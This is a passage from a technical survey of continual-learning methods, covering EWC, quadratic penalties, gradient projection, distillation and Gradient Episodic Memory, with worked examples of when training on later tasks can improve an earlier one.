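All five versions beat plain training by about 14 points or more, so EWC clearly helps in this setting. The evidence that exact calculation is better than the batch version is weaker, because its lead is 1.5 points and each average has a standard error of about 0.7 after thirty runs. Still, using 500 examples takes almost no more time than the batch version, so there is little reason not to do it. On Split MNIST the best accuracies were almost identical, but the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A researcher who copies λ from another paper could therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

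Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify a more basic problem with EWC, which leaves A nearly unprotected when the model has learned it well because the importance weights almost vanish. The squared slope with respect to the correct answer's output score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This is 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. Their analysis uses the empirical Fisher. With the exact Fisher, the corresponding quantity is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.24 to about 0.01, so the problem remains but is much milder.

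MAS avoids this problem, but its importance weights grow with the size of an output score, whether the score is positive or negative. If the correct answer scores 4 and a wrong one scores −8, MAS protects the weights behind the wrong answer more, even though moving that score to −6 would hardly change the prediction. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, since it restricts learning on new tasks for little benefit.

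Liu and Chang's remedy for EWC is to reverse the sign of every output score while computing importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large slope, as a confident mistake would. On CIFAR-100 with new classes added, they report in their supplement that this raised accuracy from 32.8% to 63.8% over five tasks, from 27.0% to 60.9% over ten and from 19.6% to 53.5% over twenty. They present their analysis as the first to find the problem, but *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, an earlier blog post, had described it and proposed making the predictions less confident before computing importance. That change improved EWC's results by 43% and SI's by 15% on a version of Split MNIST.

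These gains are large enough to cast doubt on many older comparisons in which EWC was a weak baseline. But they come from penalising changes to the right weights more strongly, and the penalty still rises equally on both sides of the anchor.

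## How a penalty on weight change can still improve an earlier task

Training with a quadratic penalty can improve task A, even though the penalty is lowest at the anchor. The penalty resists movement away from the anchor but doesn't prevent it, and some movements make the model better at A. In the simplest case, where the mathematics is exact, a quadratic penalty leads to the same weights as joint training, which often improves A.

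### When the penalty matches joint training

Write θ* for the anchor and Δ for the movement away from it. To second order, A's training loss is

L_A(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the list of slopes of A's loss at the anchor, and H, the Hessian, is the full table of second derivatives. If training on A reached a minimum, g is zero and the middle term disappears. If the loss is also exactly quadratic, the approximation has no error, and

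L_B(θ) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ = L_B(θ) + L_A(θ) − L_A(θ*)

The left side is B's loss plus the penalty, using the full Hessian and λ = 1. The right side is the joint-training loss minus a constant, which has no effect on where the minimum lies. Both procedures therefore have the same solution. (This assumes losses summed over examples. With averaged losses, λ must equal the ratio of A's dataset size to B's.)

*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a result of this kind for linear regression, where the Hessian is the same for all weights, so a stored quadratic term can reproduce the old loss exactly. For neural networks, the match is only approximate. In *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) treat EWC and related methods as second-order approximations to each task's loss and stress the importance of an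 accurate Hessian.

### Leftover training error and estimation noise

*Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expansion to show that learning B cannot lower A's training loss if that loss is already at a minimum. The change in loss is then ½ ΔᵀHΔ, which cannot be negative. This does not rule out backward transfer, which compares scores on test examples. Later learning can improve those scores by reducing leftover training error or estimation noise.

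If training on A stops before reaching a minimum, some training error is left over. The penalty omits the slope of A's loss at that point, so A can still improve, but whether it does depends entirely on B. In the one-weight model, A's best value is w = 3, training on A stopped at w = 1, and the penalty is (w − 1)². A B loss of (w − 5)² then moves the weight to 3, while a B loss of (w + 3)² moves it to −1, further from 3 than where it started.

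Estimation noise is the gap between the weights that best fit task A's training examples and the weights that would do best on new examples from A. It exists even after perfect training, because any finite set of examples has accidental features. Task B's data can reduce this noise if the two tasks have something in common. The penalty does help here, because it determines how far B's data can shift the weights estimated from A's data.

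Measuring A's training loss before and after learning B would help tell these explanations apart. If training on A reached a minimum, better test scores alongside a higher training loss suggest that B reduced estimation noise. A lower training loss means that training on A had left some error that could still be reduced.

### An example with two averages

Suppose task A is to estimate the average waiting time at one clinic and task B is to estimate it at another. The model has a single weight w, its estimate for both. Individual waits have variance σ² at each clinic, and the true averages differ by δ. The training data contain n_A waits from the first clinic and n_B from the second. The loss is half the sum of squared errors.

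Training on A puts the anchor at the average of A's observations, where the second derivative of the loss is n_A. Training on B with the matching penalty then gives

w = (n_A × A's average + n_B × B's average) / (n_A + n_B)

This is the average of all the observations pooled together, as in joint training. The expected squared distance between w and A's true average changes as follows:

before B: σ²/n_A

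after B: σ²/(n_A + n_B) + (n_B/(n_A + n_B))² δ²

The first term after B is noise, which has shrunk because there are more observations. The second is bias from mixing in a clinic with a different average. Pooling reduces A's expected error when

δ² < σ² (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

With one observation for A, three for B and σ² = 1, pooling the observations reduces A's expected squared error from 1 to 0.25 if the true averages are equal. Pooling still reduces the error if the averages differ by less than about 1.15.

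An example shows why the training loss is misleading here. Suppose the true average is 20 minutes at both clinics. A's only observation is 22, and B's are 19, 20 and 21. Learning B moves the estimate from 22 to 20.5. The squared error on A's training example rises from 0 to 2.25, but the estimate is now half a minute from the true average instead of two minutes.

The experimenter can also choose a λ other than 1, which changes how much weight A's data gets. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, give the error for any such weighting. They were studying how to supplement a small, carefully selected panel of consumers with a larger panel that might be biased. Applied to the clinics, with n_A = 1, n_B = 3 and σ² = 1, their formula gives these errors for A, which was 1 before training on B:

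| λ | Equal averages | Averages 1 apart | Averages 2 apart | A improves if the gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 0.82 |
| 1 (joint training) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 8.21 |

A stronger penalty allows improvement over a wider range of differences between the tasks, but makes the improvement smaller. The best value for A is λ = 1 + n_B δ²/σ², which is finite for any difference between the clinics. So even when the tasks are quite different, some movement towards B's data helps A on average.

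However, the gain may be too small to matter. Chen and colleagues calculate that even unlimited data from B, weighted perfectly, is worth at most σ²/δ² extra observations of A. If the clinics differ by 1, that is one extra observation, which is valuable when A has only one observation but trivial when it has ten thousand.

Choosing the best λ also requires knowing δ, which the learner has to estimate from the same noisy data. Chen and colleagues note that, for a single average, no method can do at least as well as using A's data alone at every value of δ and better at some. But they prove that, in regressions with at least five coefficients and enough data to estimate the noise, a suitable weighting beats using A's data alone, however large the bias. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes a related limit when medical researchers combine a randomised trial with possibly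 biased observational data. Without prior knowledge that the bias is small, no confidence interval that is valid for every possible bias can be much narrower than the interval from the trial alone.

### Regression with many weights

With many weights, B may be informative about some combinations of them and uninformative about others. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, analyse two linear regression tasks with n examples each and the same true weights. Their penalty holds every weight equally, with strength μ. For each direction (a combination of weights that change together) that A's data covers, their result gives the change in A's expected error as

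(σ²/n) × h_B (h_A − h_B − 2μ) / (h_B + μ)²

The quantities h_A and h_B measure how much each task's inputs vary along that direction, and therefore how much information its examples provide about the weights there. The change is negative, meaning A improves, when μ is greater than (h_A − h_B)/2. If h_A, h_B and μ are all equal, A's error along that direction halves, as it would if A had twice as much data. Without a penalty, A improves only where B's data is more informative than A's. Adding a penalty therefore makes it easier for A to improve in this setting, although the gain shrinks towards zero as μ becomes very large.

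Li and colleagues put more emphasis on the harm to B, because a strong penalty also keeps the model from learning what it can learn only from B. They construct a case in which A's data is informative about one direction and almost useless for another, while B's data is weakly informative about both. Every value of μ then either damages A in the first direction or limits learning in the second, though joint training handles both easily.

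The remedy is to use a different strength in each direction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derive the best choice for any number of tasks with the same true weights. It adds up the full Hessians of all earlier tasks, weighted by sample size, plus a small term for the error of the starting weights. If all tasks are the same size and that small term is ignored, this is the single-penalty version of EWC with a full matrix of importance weights. The expected squared error of the weights along each direction after t tasks is then

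σ² / (σ²/e₀ + n₁h₁ + … + n_t h_t)

where e₀ is the squared error of the starting weights. Each new task can only add to the denominator, so the error never rises, and it falls wherever the new data is informative. The result is slightly better than ordinary joint training, because the starting weights act as a mild extra constraint on the first task.

Zhao and colleagues checked this in simulations with twenty tasks. Each task had 150 examples for 200 weights, too few to determine the weights from one task alone. The error fell steadily and approached that of joint training. Penalising every weight equally also reduced the error when all tasks had similar inputs, but the error stayed roughly flat when different tasks were informative about different directions.

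All of this makes the generous assumption that the tasks have the same true weights (δ = 0 in the clinic example). Zhao and colleagues expect small differences to add an error term and large ones to make later tasks harmful, but they leave the analysis to future work. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) allows true weights that vary randomly around a common average, and finds that the best strength for an equal penalty grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. This makes sense because the anchor summarises more data with each task.

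An explicit penalty may not be necessary. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) shows that taking a fixed number of small gradient steps on each task does almost as well as the best equal penalty. The step size must shrink roughly as ln T / T for T tasks, so one tuned on ten tasks would need to be about 3% as large for a thousand. However, the paper's error measure averages over all tasks, so a good result could come from better learning of later tasks without much gain on the first.

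### Revising earlier estimates when the tasks differ

When the clinics' averages differ by 2, the best λ for A is 13, which lowers A's error to 0.81. But the model has only one weight for both clinics, so B's error would be 3.3, compared with 0.33 from fitting B's data alone. Keeping a separate estimate for each task avoids this conflict, and A's estimate can still use information from B.

Bayesian methods can improve an earlier task by treating later data as evidence about it. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) notes that once a later task's data has arrived, predictions for the earlier task should take both datasets into account. If the tasks have different weights, the learner also needs a model of how those weights are related. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) studies the case where each task's weights are a linear function of the previous task's,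 plus random noise. A Kalman filter estimates the newest task's weights from all the data so far, and a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother then works backwards to revise the estimates for earlier tasks. Together they give positive backward transfer, which the tutorial describes as much less well understood in theory than avoiding forgetting.

*Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees* (2023) uses the same smoother. In its simplest form, the revision is

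revised A = A + [s_A / (s_A + d²)] × (revised B − A)

where s_A is the expected squared error of A's current estimate and d² is the expected squared change from one task to the next. In the clinic example, s_A is 1. If the averages typically differ by about 2, then d² is 4, and A's estimate moves a fifth of the way towards B's revised estimate. A's expected error falls to 0.81, as with the best λ, but B keeps its own estimate and does not pay for A's improvement. No stored data from A is needed for this, only its estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate.

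Later tasks can also improve earlier ones in neural networks. *Low-Rank Filtering and Smoothing for Sequential Deep Learning* (2024) stores a separate model for each of five tasks built from gradually changing images of tissue samples, then revises the earlier models in a step called smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy on the first task from 61% to 70% without any further access to data. The experiment deliberately used few examples per task, because estimation noise is largest there and later data should help most. The result is encouraging, but the method differs from standard EWC, which keeps only one current model.

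### Why deep networks depart from joint training

The penalty matches joint training exactly only if it uses the full Hessian with λ = 1, the earlier task's loss is quadratic, and training on that task reached a minimum. Standard EWC on a deep network usually meets none of these conditions.

EWC keeps only the Hessian's diagonal, which can make the penalty far too weak. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 100 weights, and the model perfectly fits task A's only training example. Raising each weight by 0.01 raises the output by 1 and A's loss by 0.5, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.005, a hundred times too small. Karpel and Soudry note that a full matrix could in principle eliminate forgetting.

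A larger λ compensates for the weakness, which may partly explain why EWC tends to need a larger λ than its derivation implies. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* derives the single-penalty version of EWC as a special case of a broader Bayesian method. It finds that the derivation weights tasks of equal size equally, but experimenters get better results with a heavier penalty. A larger λ also increases the resistance to harmless changes, such as those that cancel out. Where the penalty was already strong enough, the extra weight reduces what A can gain, as the bottom rows of the clinic table show.

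The curvature of a network's loss also changes with distance from the anchor. Suppose a classifier assigns 98.2% probability to the correct answer on one of A's examples. The second derivative of the loss with respect to its output score is then about 0.018. If training on B lowers that score by 8, the classifier becomes equally confident in the wrong answer and the loss rises by 4. A quadratic penalty with the same curvature at the anchor would rise by only 0.57.

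Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the effect of distance from the anchor by raising the learning rate, which makes the weights move further. On twenty rotated versions of the MNIST digits, forgetting with EWC rose from 15 points at the lowest rate to about 23 at the highest. They attribute this to approximations that fail far from the anchor. But final accuracy also rose, from 71% to 76%. Adding forgetting back to final accuracy suggests that average accuracy just after learning each task rose from roughly 86% to 98%, so at the lowest rate the network had learned less that it could forget. On this benchmark, forgetting also increased at higher rates with replay, which does not rely on an approximation around the anchor.

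EWC lost accuracy on earlier tasks in every setting Lanzillotta and colleagues tried across their three benchmarks. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts gains only when the penalty is accurate, the tasks are close and the earlier task has little data. But the fact that EWC can improve an earlier task in theory is a poor guide to what it usually does.

Even a method that matches joint training may show little backward transfer. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* tests its method on all of CIFAR-10, followed by five sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. With a few extra parameters for each task, the method reached 80.0% accuracy, which equalled joint training and was clearly better than separate networks. This suggests that training on some tasks could improve accuracy on others. Yet backward transfer was near zero for many of the best methods, while this method's forward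 transfer was 8.5 points. Task order probably matters here, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so the first task had less estimation noise to remove than the later ones and less to gain from transfer.

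## Orthogonal projection, freezing and distillation

Orthogonal projection, freezing and distillation try to preserve the network's behaviour on an earlier task more directly than a quadratic penalty does. Orthogonal projection removes part of each update, freezing stops some weights from changing, and distillation trains the network to keep producing its old outputs. All three therefore resist changes that would improve performance on the earlier task as well as changes that would harm it.

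### Gradient Projection Memory

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) starts from the fact that training a layer on an input x changes the layer's output only for inputs that are not perpendicular to x. The layer multiplies x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the list of errors passed back from later layers. A gradient step of size η therefore changes the layer's output on another input v by −ηδ(x·v), which is zero if v is perpendicular to x.

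To protect A, the method removes from B's updates whatever lies along A's inputs. When training on A ends, it passes a sample of A's examples through the network and collects the inputs that reach each layer. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, ranks directions by how much of the inputs' total squared length they account for. The method keeps enough of the top directions to reach a threshold, such as 95% or 99%, and stores them as the columns of a matrix M. During training on B, it replaces each layer's gradient G with

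G − G M Mᵀ

The subtracted term is the part of the gradient that lies within the stored directions. If an input x from A also lies within them, then MMᵀx = x, and the corrected gradient multiplied by x is Gx − Gx = 0. The total change in the weights, ΔW, is a sum of steps along corrected gradients, so ΔWx = 0 and (W + ΔW)x = Wx. The first layer's outputs on A's inputs therefore stay the same, as do the second layer's inputs, and so on through the network, however far the weights move. After training on B, the method adds to M the main directions of B's inputs that M does not already contain.

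Suppose a layer's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A's only training input is (1, 0), with correct output 3, and training on A stopped early at weights (1, 0), where the output is 1. B's input is (1, 1), with correct output 5. Plain training raises both weights equally until they reach (3, 2), which gives the right answer on both tasks. Projection blocks any change to the first weight, so training ends at (1, 4), and A's output is still 1. If B's correct output were −3 instead, plain training would end at (−1, −2) and double A's error from 2 to 4, which projection would prevent. Projection blocks the change to the first weight in both cases because M records which directions A uses, but not which way along them lowers A's loss.

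The loss of helpful changes is probably greatest when the tasks are related, because B's updates can affect A's outputs only through the overlap between the two tasks' inputs, and similar tasks tend to overlap more. *Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* (2026) notes that earlier orthogonal methods could not relearn or adjust old tasks. Its own version protects the main directions of every category except the one being trained, so the network can return to a category later.

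In practice, A's inputs extend a little beyond the stored directions, so its outputs can still change. Saha and colleagues measured BWT of zero, to two decimal places, on Split CIFAR-100, but about −3 points on ten shuffled versions of the MNIST digits, where they set the first layer's threshold at 95%. Forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 fell as they raised the threshold, so the changes the projection failed to prevent did more harm than good. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) offers the explanation that, even after projection, updates to the early layers line up with directions in which the old task's loss curves steeply. The paper adds a second projection, based on the later layers' weights, to remove more of the harmful part of these updates.

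Changes outside the protected directions are not always harmful, though. In *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, updating earlier prompts only outside those directions raised accuracy on the earlier task by about two points on average over six pairs of tasks. The method protects only a limited number of gradient directions for each prompt, so the outputs can still change considerably.

Projection also uses up the network's capacity to learn. After training on five dissimilar image datasets, Saha and colleagues' method had blocked weight updates in 78% of the available directions. Once it blocks all of them, the shared layers can learn nothing new.

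### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect a different subspace. They treat all the network's weights as one vector and store gradients of the network's output scores on some of A's examples. Each stored gradient is the direction in which a score changes fastest, so a small step perpendicular to all of them leaves those scores almost unchanged. They use gradients of the scores because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes on well-learned examples, which also weakens EWC's importance weights.

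To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct answer's score, for 200 examples in their MNIST experiments. Updates for B then cannot easily raise or lower that score. The scores of wrong answers can still change, so predictions on A can get better or worse.

The protection weakens as the weights move, because the stored gradients were computed at the end of training on A, so large learning rates made the method perform worse. After training on five shuffled versions of the digits, the method's accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for plain training and 93.2% for joint training. Gradient Projection Memory doesn't depend on small steps, and Saha and colleagues found that it used about 400 times less memory on a similar benchmark.

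### Freezing

Freezing protects A by leaving the weights A uses unchanged. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) describes several versions. PackNet prunes the less important weights after each task, retrains the rest and keeps a mask that records which weights the task uses. HAT (Hard Attention to the Task) learns a mask over the network's units instead. Progressive neural networks add a new column of layers for each task, with connections that let the new column use the features of earlier ones.

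Researchers working with large pretrained models more often freeze the whole model and train only a prompt or an adapter (a few extra weights inserted into the model) for each task. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* lists five earlier prompt-based methods, none of which updates a task's prompt after later tasks arrive.

Freezing still allows forward transfer, because B can use the features learned on A. In a progressive network, connections run only from old columns to new ones, so nothing learned in B's column can change A's outputs. A's outputs are also fixed when both the model and A's prompt are frozen, even if B's data would have corrected an obvious error on A.

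### Distillation

Distillation constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, begin by running B's images through the old network and recording the probabilities it gives to A's classes. They then train on B with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_B + λ × average over B's images of (−Σ_k q_k log p_k)

Here q_k is the old network's probability for A's class k, and p_k is the current network's. Li and Hoiem also soften both sets of probabilities, which gives the smaller ones more influence. The method, LwF, needs none of A's images. When a third task arrives, it records the outputs for all earlier tasks again, so any change since the last recording, good or bad, becomes part of the new target.

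Suppose task A is to tell cats from dogs, and one of task B's photographs contains a cat. The old network gave a 60% probability that it was a cat. Without the softening, the matching term is lowest when the current network also gives 60%. Raising the probability to 90% increases the term about as much as lowering it to 23%, even though raising it makes the prediction better.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato argued that keeping past predictions "invariant" through distillation would make positive backward transfer impossible, and gave this as a reason to constrain losses instead. *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition* (2019) extends the argument to weight penalties, calling improvement through such methods "unlikely, if not entirely unachievable". Accuracy on A could not change if predictions on A never changed, but LwF only discourages changes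 in predictions, and only on B's images.

The example of the two clinics shows that distillation with a soft matching term can, in principle, allow positive backward transfer. The model in that example gives the same estimate, w, for every patient. Matching the old estimate w_A on B's three observations, with squared error, adds a quadratic penalty on w, λ × 3(w − w_A)²/2, to the loss. If the clinics have the same true average and λ = 1, the expected squared error for A falls from 1 to 0.33. With λ = 1/3 it falls to 0.25, the same as with joint training.

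The experimental results are less encouraging. Li and Hoiem began with networks trained on over a million images of objects or scenes and then added one smaller task. On AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, accuracy on the original task fell in all seven pairs of tasks. It fell by 0.8 to 3.8 points in six pairs and by 7.3 points in the seventh, where the new task was recognising handwritten digits, probably because matching outputs on digits does little to preserve outputs on photographs. But joint training did not improve the original task in any of these pairs either, so there may have been little to gain.

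Oren and Wolf provide a better test, because their tasks had only 500 images per class. The table shows BWT in points, then final accuracy, for models told which task each image came from. All methods used data augmentation, training on randomly shifted, flipped and recoloured images.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF (distillation) | −0.2 / 80.3% | −1.5 / 86.6% | −2.1 / 78.6% |
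| HAT (masks) | −0.1 / 70.5% | 0.0 / 78.4% | 0.0 / 67.3% |
| EWC (quadratic penalty) | 0.0 / 62.9% | −0.5 / 75.2% | −1.5 / 63.8% |
| Joint training on all tasks so far | +2.4 / 85.3% | +1.7 / 93.2% | +2.2 / 86.7% |

Joint training improved earlier tasks by about two points, so these benchmarks left some room for improvement. Part of that gain may come from training on the earlier tasks' images again. The gain was larger without augmentation, at 3.0 to 4.5 points, as one would expect if later data reduces estimation noise. Neither HAT nor LwF achieved any of this gain. LwF still had much higher final accuracy than HAT, but some of its lead may come from the choice of network, since Oren and Wolf could not get HAT to work well on the network that suited LwF.

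EWC had a slightly positive BWT in one setting, +0.7 ± 0.4 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without augmentation, but its final accuracy there was almost nine points lower than HAT's on the same type of network.

### Natural Continual Learning

Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, combine a quadratic penalty with a soft form of projection. Let Λ be the matrix of importance weights from earlier tasks, including interactions between weights, and let θ* be the anchor. Each step is

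θ ← θ − γ [ Λ⁻¹ ∇L_B(θ) + (θ − θ*) ]

where γ is the step size. Multiplying B's gradient by the inverse of Λ shrinks it in directions that matter to earlier tasks. If Λ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same slope moves the weights a hundredth as far in the first. The second term pulls the weights back towards the anchor.

Training settles where the bracket is zero. Multiplying the bracket by Λ gives ∇L_B(θ) + Λ(θ − θ*) = 0, which is also the condition for a minimum of B's loss plus the ordinary quadratic penalty. Natural Continual Learning can therefore improve A whenever the penalty can, including in the simple cases where the penalty matches joint training. Without the pull towards the anchor, the shrunken steps would eventually reach a minimum of B's loss, however bad that was for A. Strict projection avoids this because it allows no movement in the protected directions.

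The path that training takes through weight space can still affect the result. In a two-weight example, Kao and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss makes the network temporarily forget A, while their method goes around the region where A's loss is high. When B's loss has several minima, ordinary gradient descent can end at one where the network has permanently forgotten A.

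This suggests another reason why quadratic penalties tend to need a large λ. In recurrent networks trained on six neuroscience tasks, a penalty with λ = 1 failed badly, but values between 100 and 1,000 did about as well as projection. Kao and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, which rescales each weight's steps, and suspected that a large λ made this rescaling resemble multiplication by Λ⁻¹. When they used the large λ only to compute the rescaling and kept λ = 1 in the gradient, performance also recovered. This is fairly strong evidence that part of the benefit came from the path the weights took during training, not from a heavier penalty on the final weights.

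### Relaxed projection

Several methods loosen strict projection because it limits what the network can learn, but most do so to help the new task. *TRGP* (2022) identifies earlier tasks that seem related to B and learns a scaling matrix that adapts their weights for B. It stores this matrix for B alone and still keeps updates to the shared weights orthogonal to earlier tasks' inputs. B can therefore benefit from what the network learned on A, but training on B does not improve performance on A.

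Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, reopen the protected directions closest to the main directions of B's gradients and penalise large changes within them. Their standard version writes these changes into the shared weights, so A's outputs can change too. This version needs no extra parameters, whereas they found that TRGP needed about fifty times the original network's parameters after twenty tasks.

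Reopening a direction allows A to improve but doesn't ensure that it will. In the two-weight example, B's gradient has a large component along the first weight whether B's correct output is 5 or −3. A rule based only on the size of this component would reopen the direction in both cases, which would help A in the first and harm it in the second. To distinguish the two cases, the method would also need the sign of A's gradient along the first weight.

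## Gradient Episodic Memory: constraints that block only harmful updates

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) keeps some examples from each earlier task and recomputes their loss during later training to find the sign of that task's gradient. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato store the last few examples of each task. GEM changes an update only if it would raise the loss on these stored examples.

### From losses to angles

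Write L for the new task's loss on the current batch, and L_k for the average loss on the stored examples of earlier task k. While the model learns task t, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato want to solve

minimise L(θ) subject to L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_{t−1}) for every k < t

where θ_{t−1} are the weights at the end of the previous task. The constraint is one-sided, because L_k may fall by any amount but may not rise. They decided against simply adding L_k to the training loss, since they expected the network to overfit the few stored examples.

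To avoid solving this problem in full at every step, they replace it with a local test. Let g be the gradient of L and g_k the gradient of L_k, both at the current weights. A small step along −g, of size α, changes the earlier task's loss by

L_k(θ − αg) − L_k(θ) ≈ −α⟨g, g_k⟩

The inner product ⟨g, g_k⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point within 90 degrees of each other, and the step then lowers both losses. GEM therefore requires

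⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t

and uses g unchanged if this holds. There is no need to keep the old model for comparison, because a loss that never rises in any single step cannot rise overall.

### Correcting a harmful update

If the test fails for at least one earlier task, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that passes for all of them:

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t

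This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The unknown g̃ has one entry per weight, about 1.1 million in the network Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used for CIFAR-100. The dual, an equivalent problem, has only one unknown per earlier task.

To derive it, let G be the matrix whose rows are g_1, …, g_{t−1}, so that the constraints read Gg̃ ≥ 0. Give each constraint a multiplier v_k ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

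½‖g̃ − g‖² − vᵀGg̃

Setting its derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives g̃ = g + Gᵀv. Substituting this back leaves a problem in v alone:

minimise ½ vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0

The matrix GGᵀ contains the inner products between the earlier tasks' gradients. With twenty tasks it has at most 19 rows, so the problem is quick to solve. The corrected update is g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + … + v_{t−1}g_{t−1}, which adds just enough of the earlier gradients to remove every conflict. With one earlier task, the multiplier v₁ is −⟨g, g₁⟩/‖g₁‖² if the gradients conflict and zero otherwise.

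The paper puts a minus sign in front of the rows of G but still requires Gg̃ ≥ 0. As printed, this constraint would forbid every update that helps an earlier task. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, keep the minus sign and reverse the inequality, which is equivalent to the version above. Facebook's released code for the original paper has the correct signs.

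GEM and orthogonal projection differ only when the new task's update would help the earlier task. Suppose the new task's gradient is g = (1, 0) and the earlier task's is g₁ = (1, 1). Their inner product is 1, so the update lowers both losses and GEM keeps it. Orthogonal projection removes the part of g that lies along g₁, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). The earlier task gains nothing, and the new task learns more slowly. If g₁ = (−1, 1) instead, the inner product is −1 and both methods give (0.5, 0.5).

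### The same example under every rule

The table shows the result of applying each rule to a model with a single weight θ. The earlier task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², and training on that task stopped early at θ = 0.6, where the loss is 0.08. The new task's loss is ½(θ − 1.2)² in the first case and ½θ² in the second. The quadratic penalty has an importance weight of 1, and training takes small steps until θ stops changing.

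| Rule | New optimum at 1.2: final θ | Earlier task's loss | New optimum at 0: final θ | Earlier task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.2 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Joint training | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Quadratic penalty, λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.245 |
| Quadratic penalty, λ = 9 | 0.66 | 0.058 | 0.54 | 0.106 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.6 | 0.080 |
| GEM, local test | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.080 |
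| GEM, original constraint | 1.2 | 0.020 | 0.6 | 0.080 |

With λ = 1, the penalty lets θ move by 0.3 in either direction. This almost eliminates the earlier task's loss in the first case and triples it in the second. A stronger penalty reduces both the benefit and the harm. GEM allows the helpful update and blocks the harmful one, but in the second case this also stops the model from learning the new task, whose loss stays at 0.18 instead of falling to 0.045 as it does under the penalty with λ = 1. A real network has many other weights, so GEM can usually find an update that still improves the new task.

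GEM's two versions set different limits on θ in the first case. The original constraint compares the earlier task's loss with its value before the new task began, so the loss can fall and then rise again to that value. This allows any θ up to 1.4, where the loss returns to 0.08. The local test compares each step only with the step before, so it stops θ at 1.0, which is the best point for the earlier task but short of the new task's optimum.

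### The margin

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add a small constant γ, called the margin, to the multipliers because they found this favoured backward transfer. They tried values from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 for all three benchmarks. The released code instead requires every multiplier to be at least γ.

Suppose g = (1, 0) and g₁ = (−1, 3). The conflict is mild, so the multiplier is only 0.1 and the corrected update is (0.9, 0.3), which leaves the earlier loss unchanged for a small step. With a minimum multiplier of 0.5, the update becomes (0.5, 1.5). Its inner product with g₁ is 4, so the step now lowers the earlier loss.

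A short calculation shows what the minimum does in general. Writing v = u + γ, with u ≥ 0, turns the dual into the ordinary GEM problem for a different starting gradient:

g + γ(g₁ + … + g_{t−1})

When an update conflicts with any earlier task, GEM's released code adds half the gradient of every earlier task, including those with no conflict, and then projects the result. Before projection, this sum is the gradient of the new task's loss plus γ times the losses on all the stored examples, where γ is the margin, set to 0.5. The code therefore trains on the stored examples, which is replay. AImageLab's *GEM*, a later implementation, also uses a margin of 0.5 by default.

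The margin adds a second possible source of positive backward transfer in the paper's results. An earlier task could improve because the new task's updates happened to help it, or because the margin led to further training on the earlier task's own examples.

### What the experiments measured

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on rotated digits, shuffled digits and CIFAR-100 photographs, with twenty tasks each. A digit task had 1,000 training examples, and a CIFAR-100 task had five classes and 2,500 training examples. The model normally saw the data once, in batches of ten, so a digit task lasted 100 steps. GEM kept 256 examples per task, more than a quarter of the training data for a digit task. The released script runs each experiment with a single random seed.

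They also ran plain training and EWC for one, two and five passes through the rotated digits. The table gives final accuracy and then BWT.

| Method | 1 pass | 2 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
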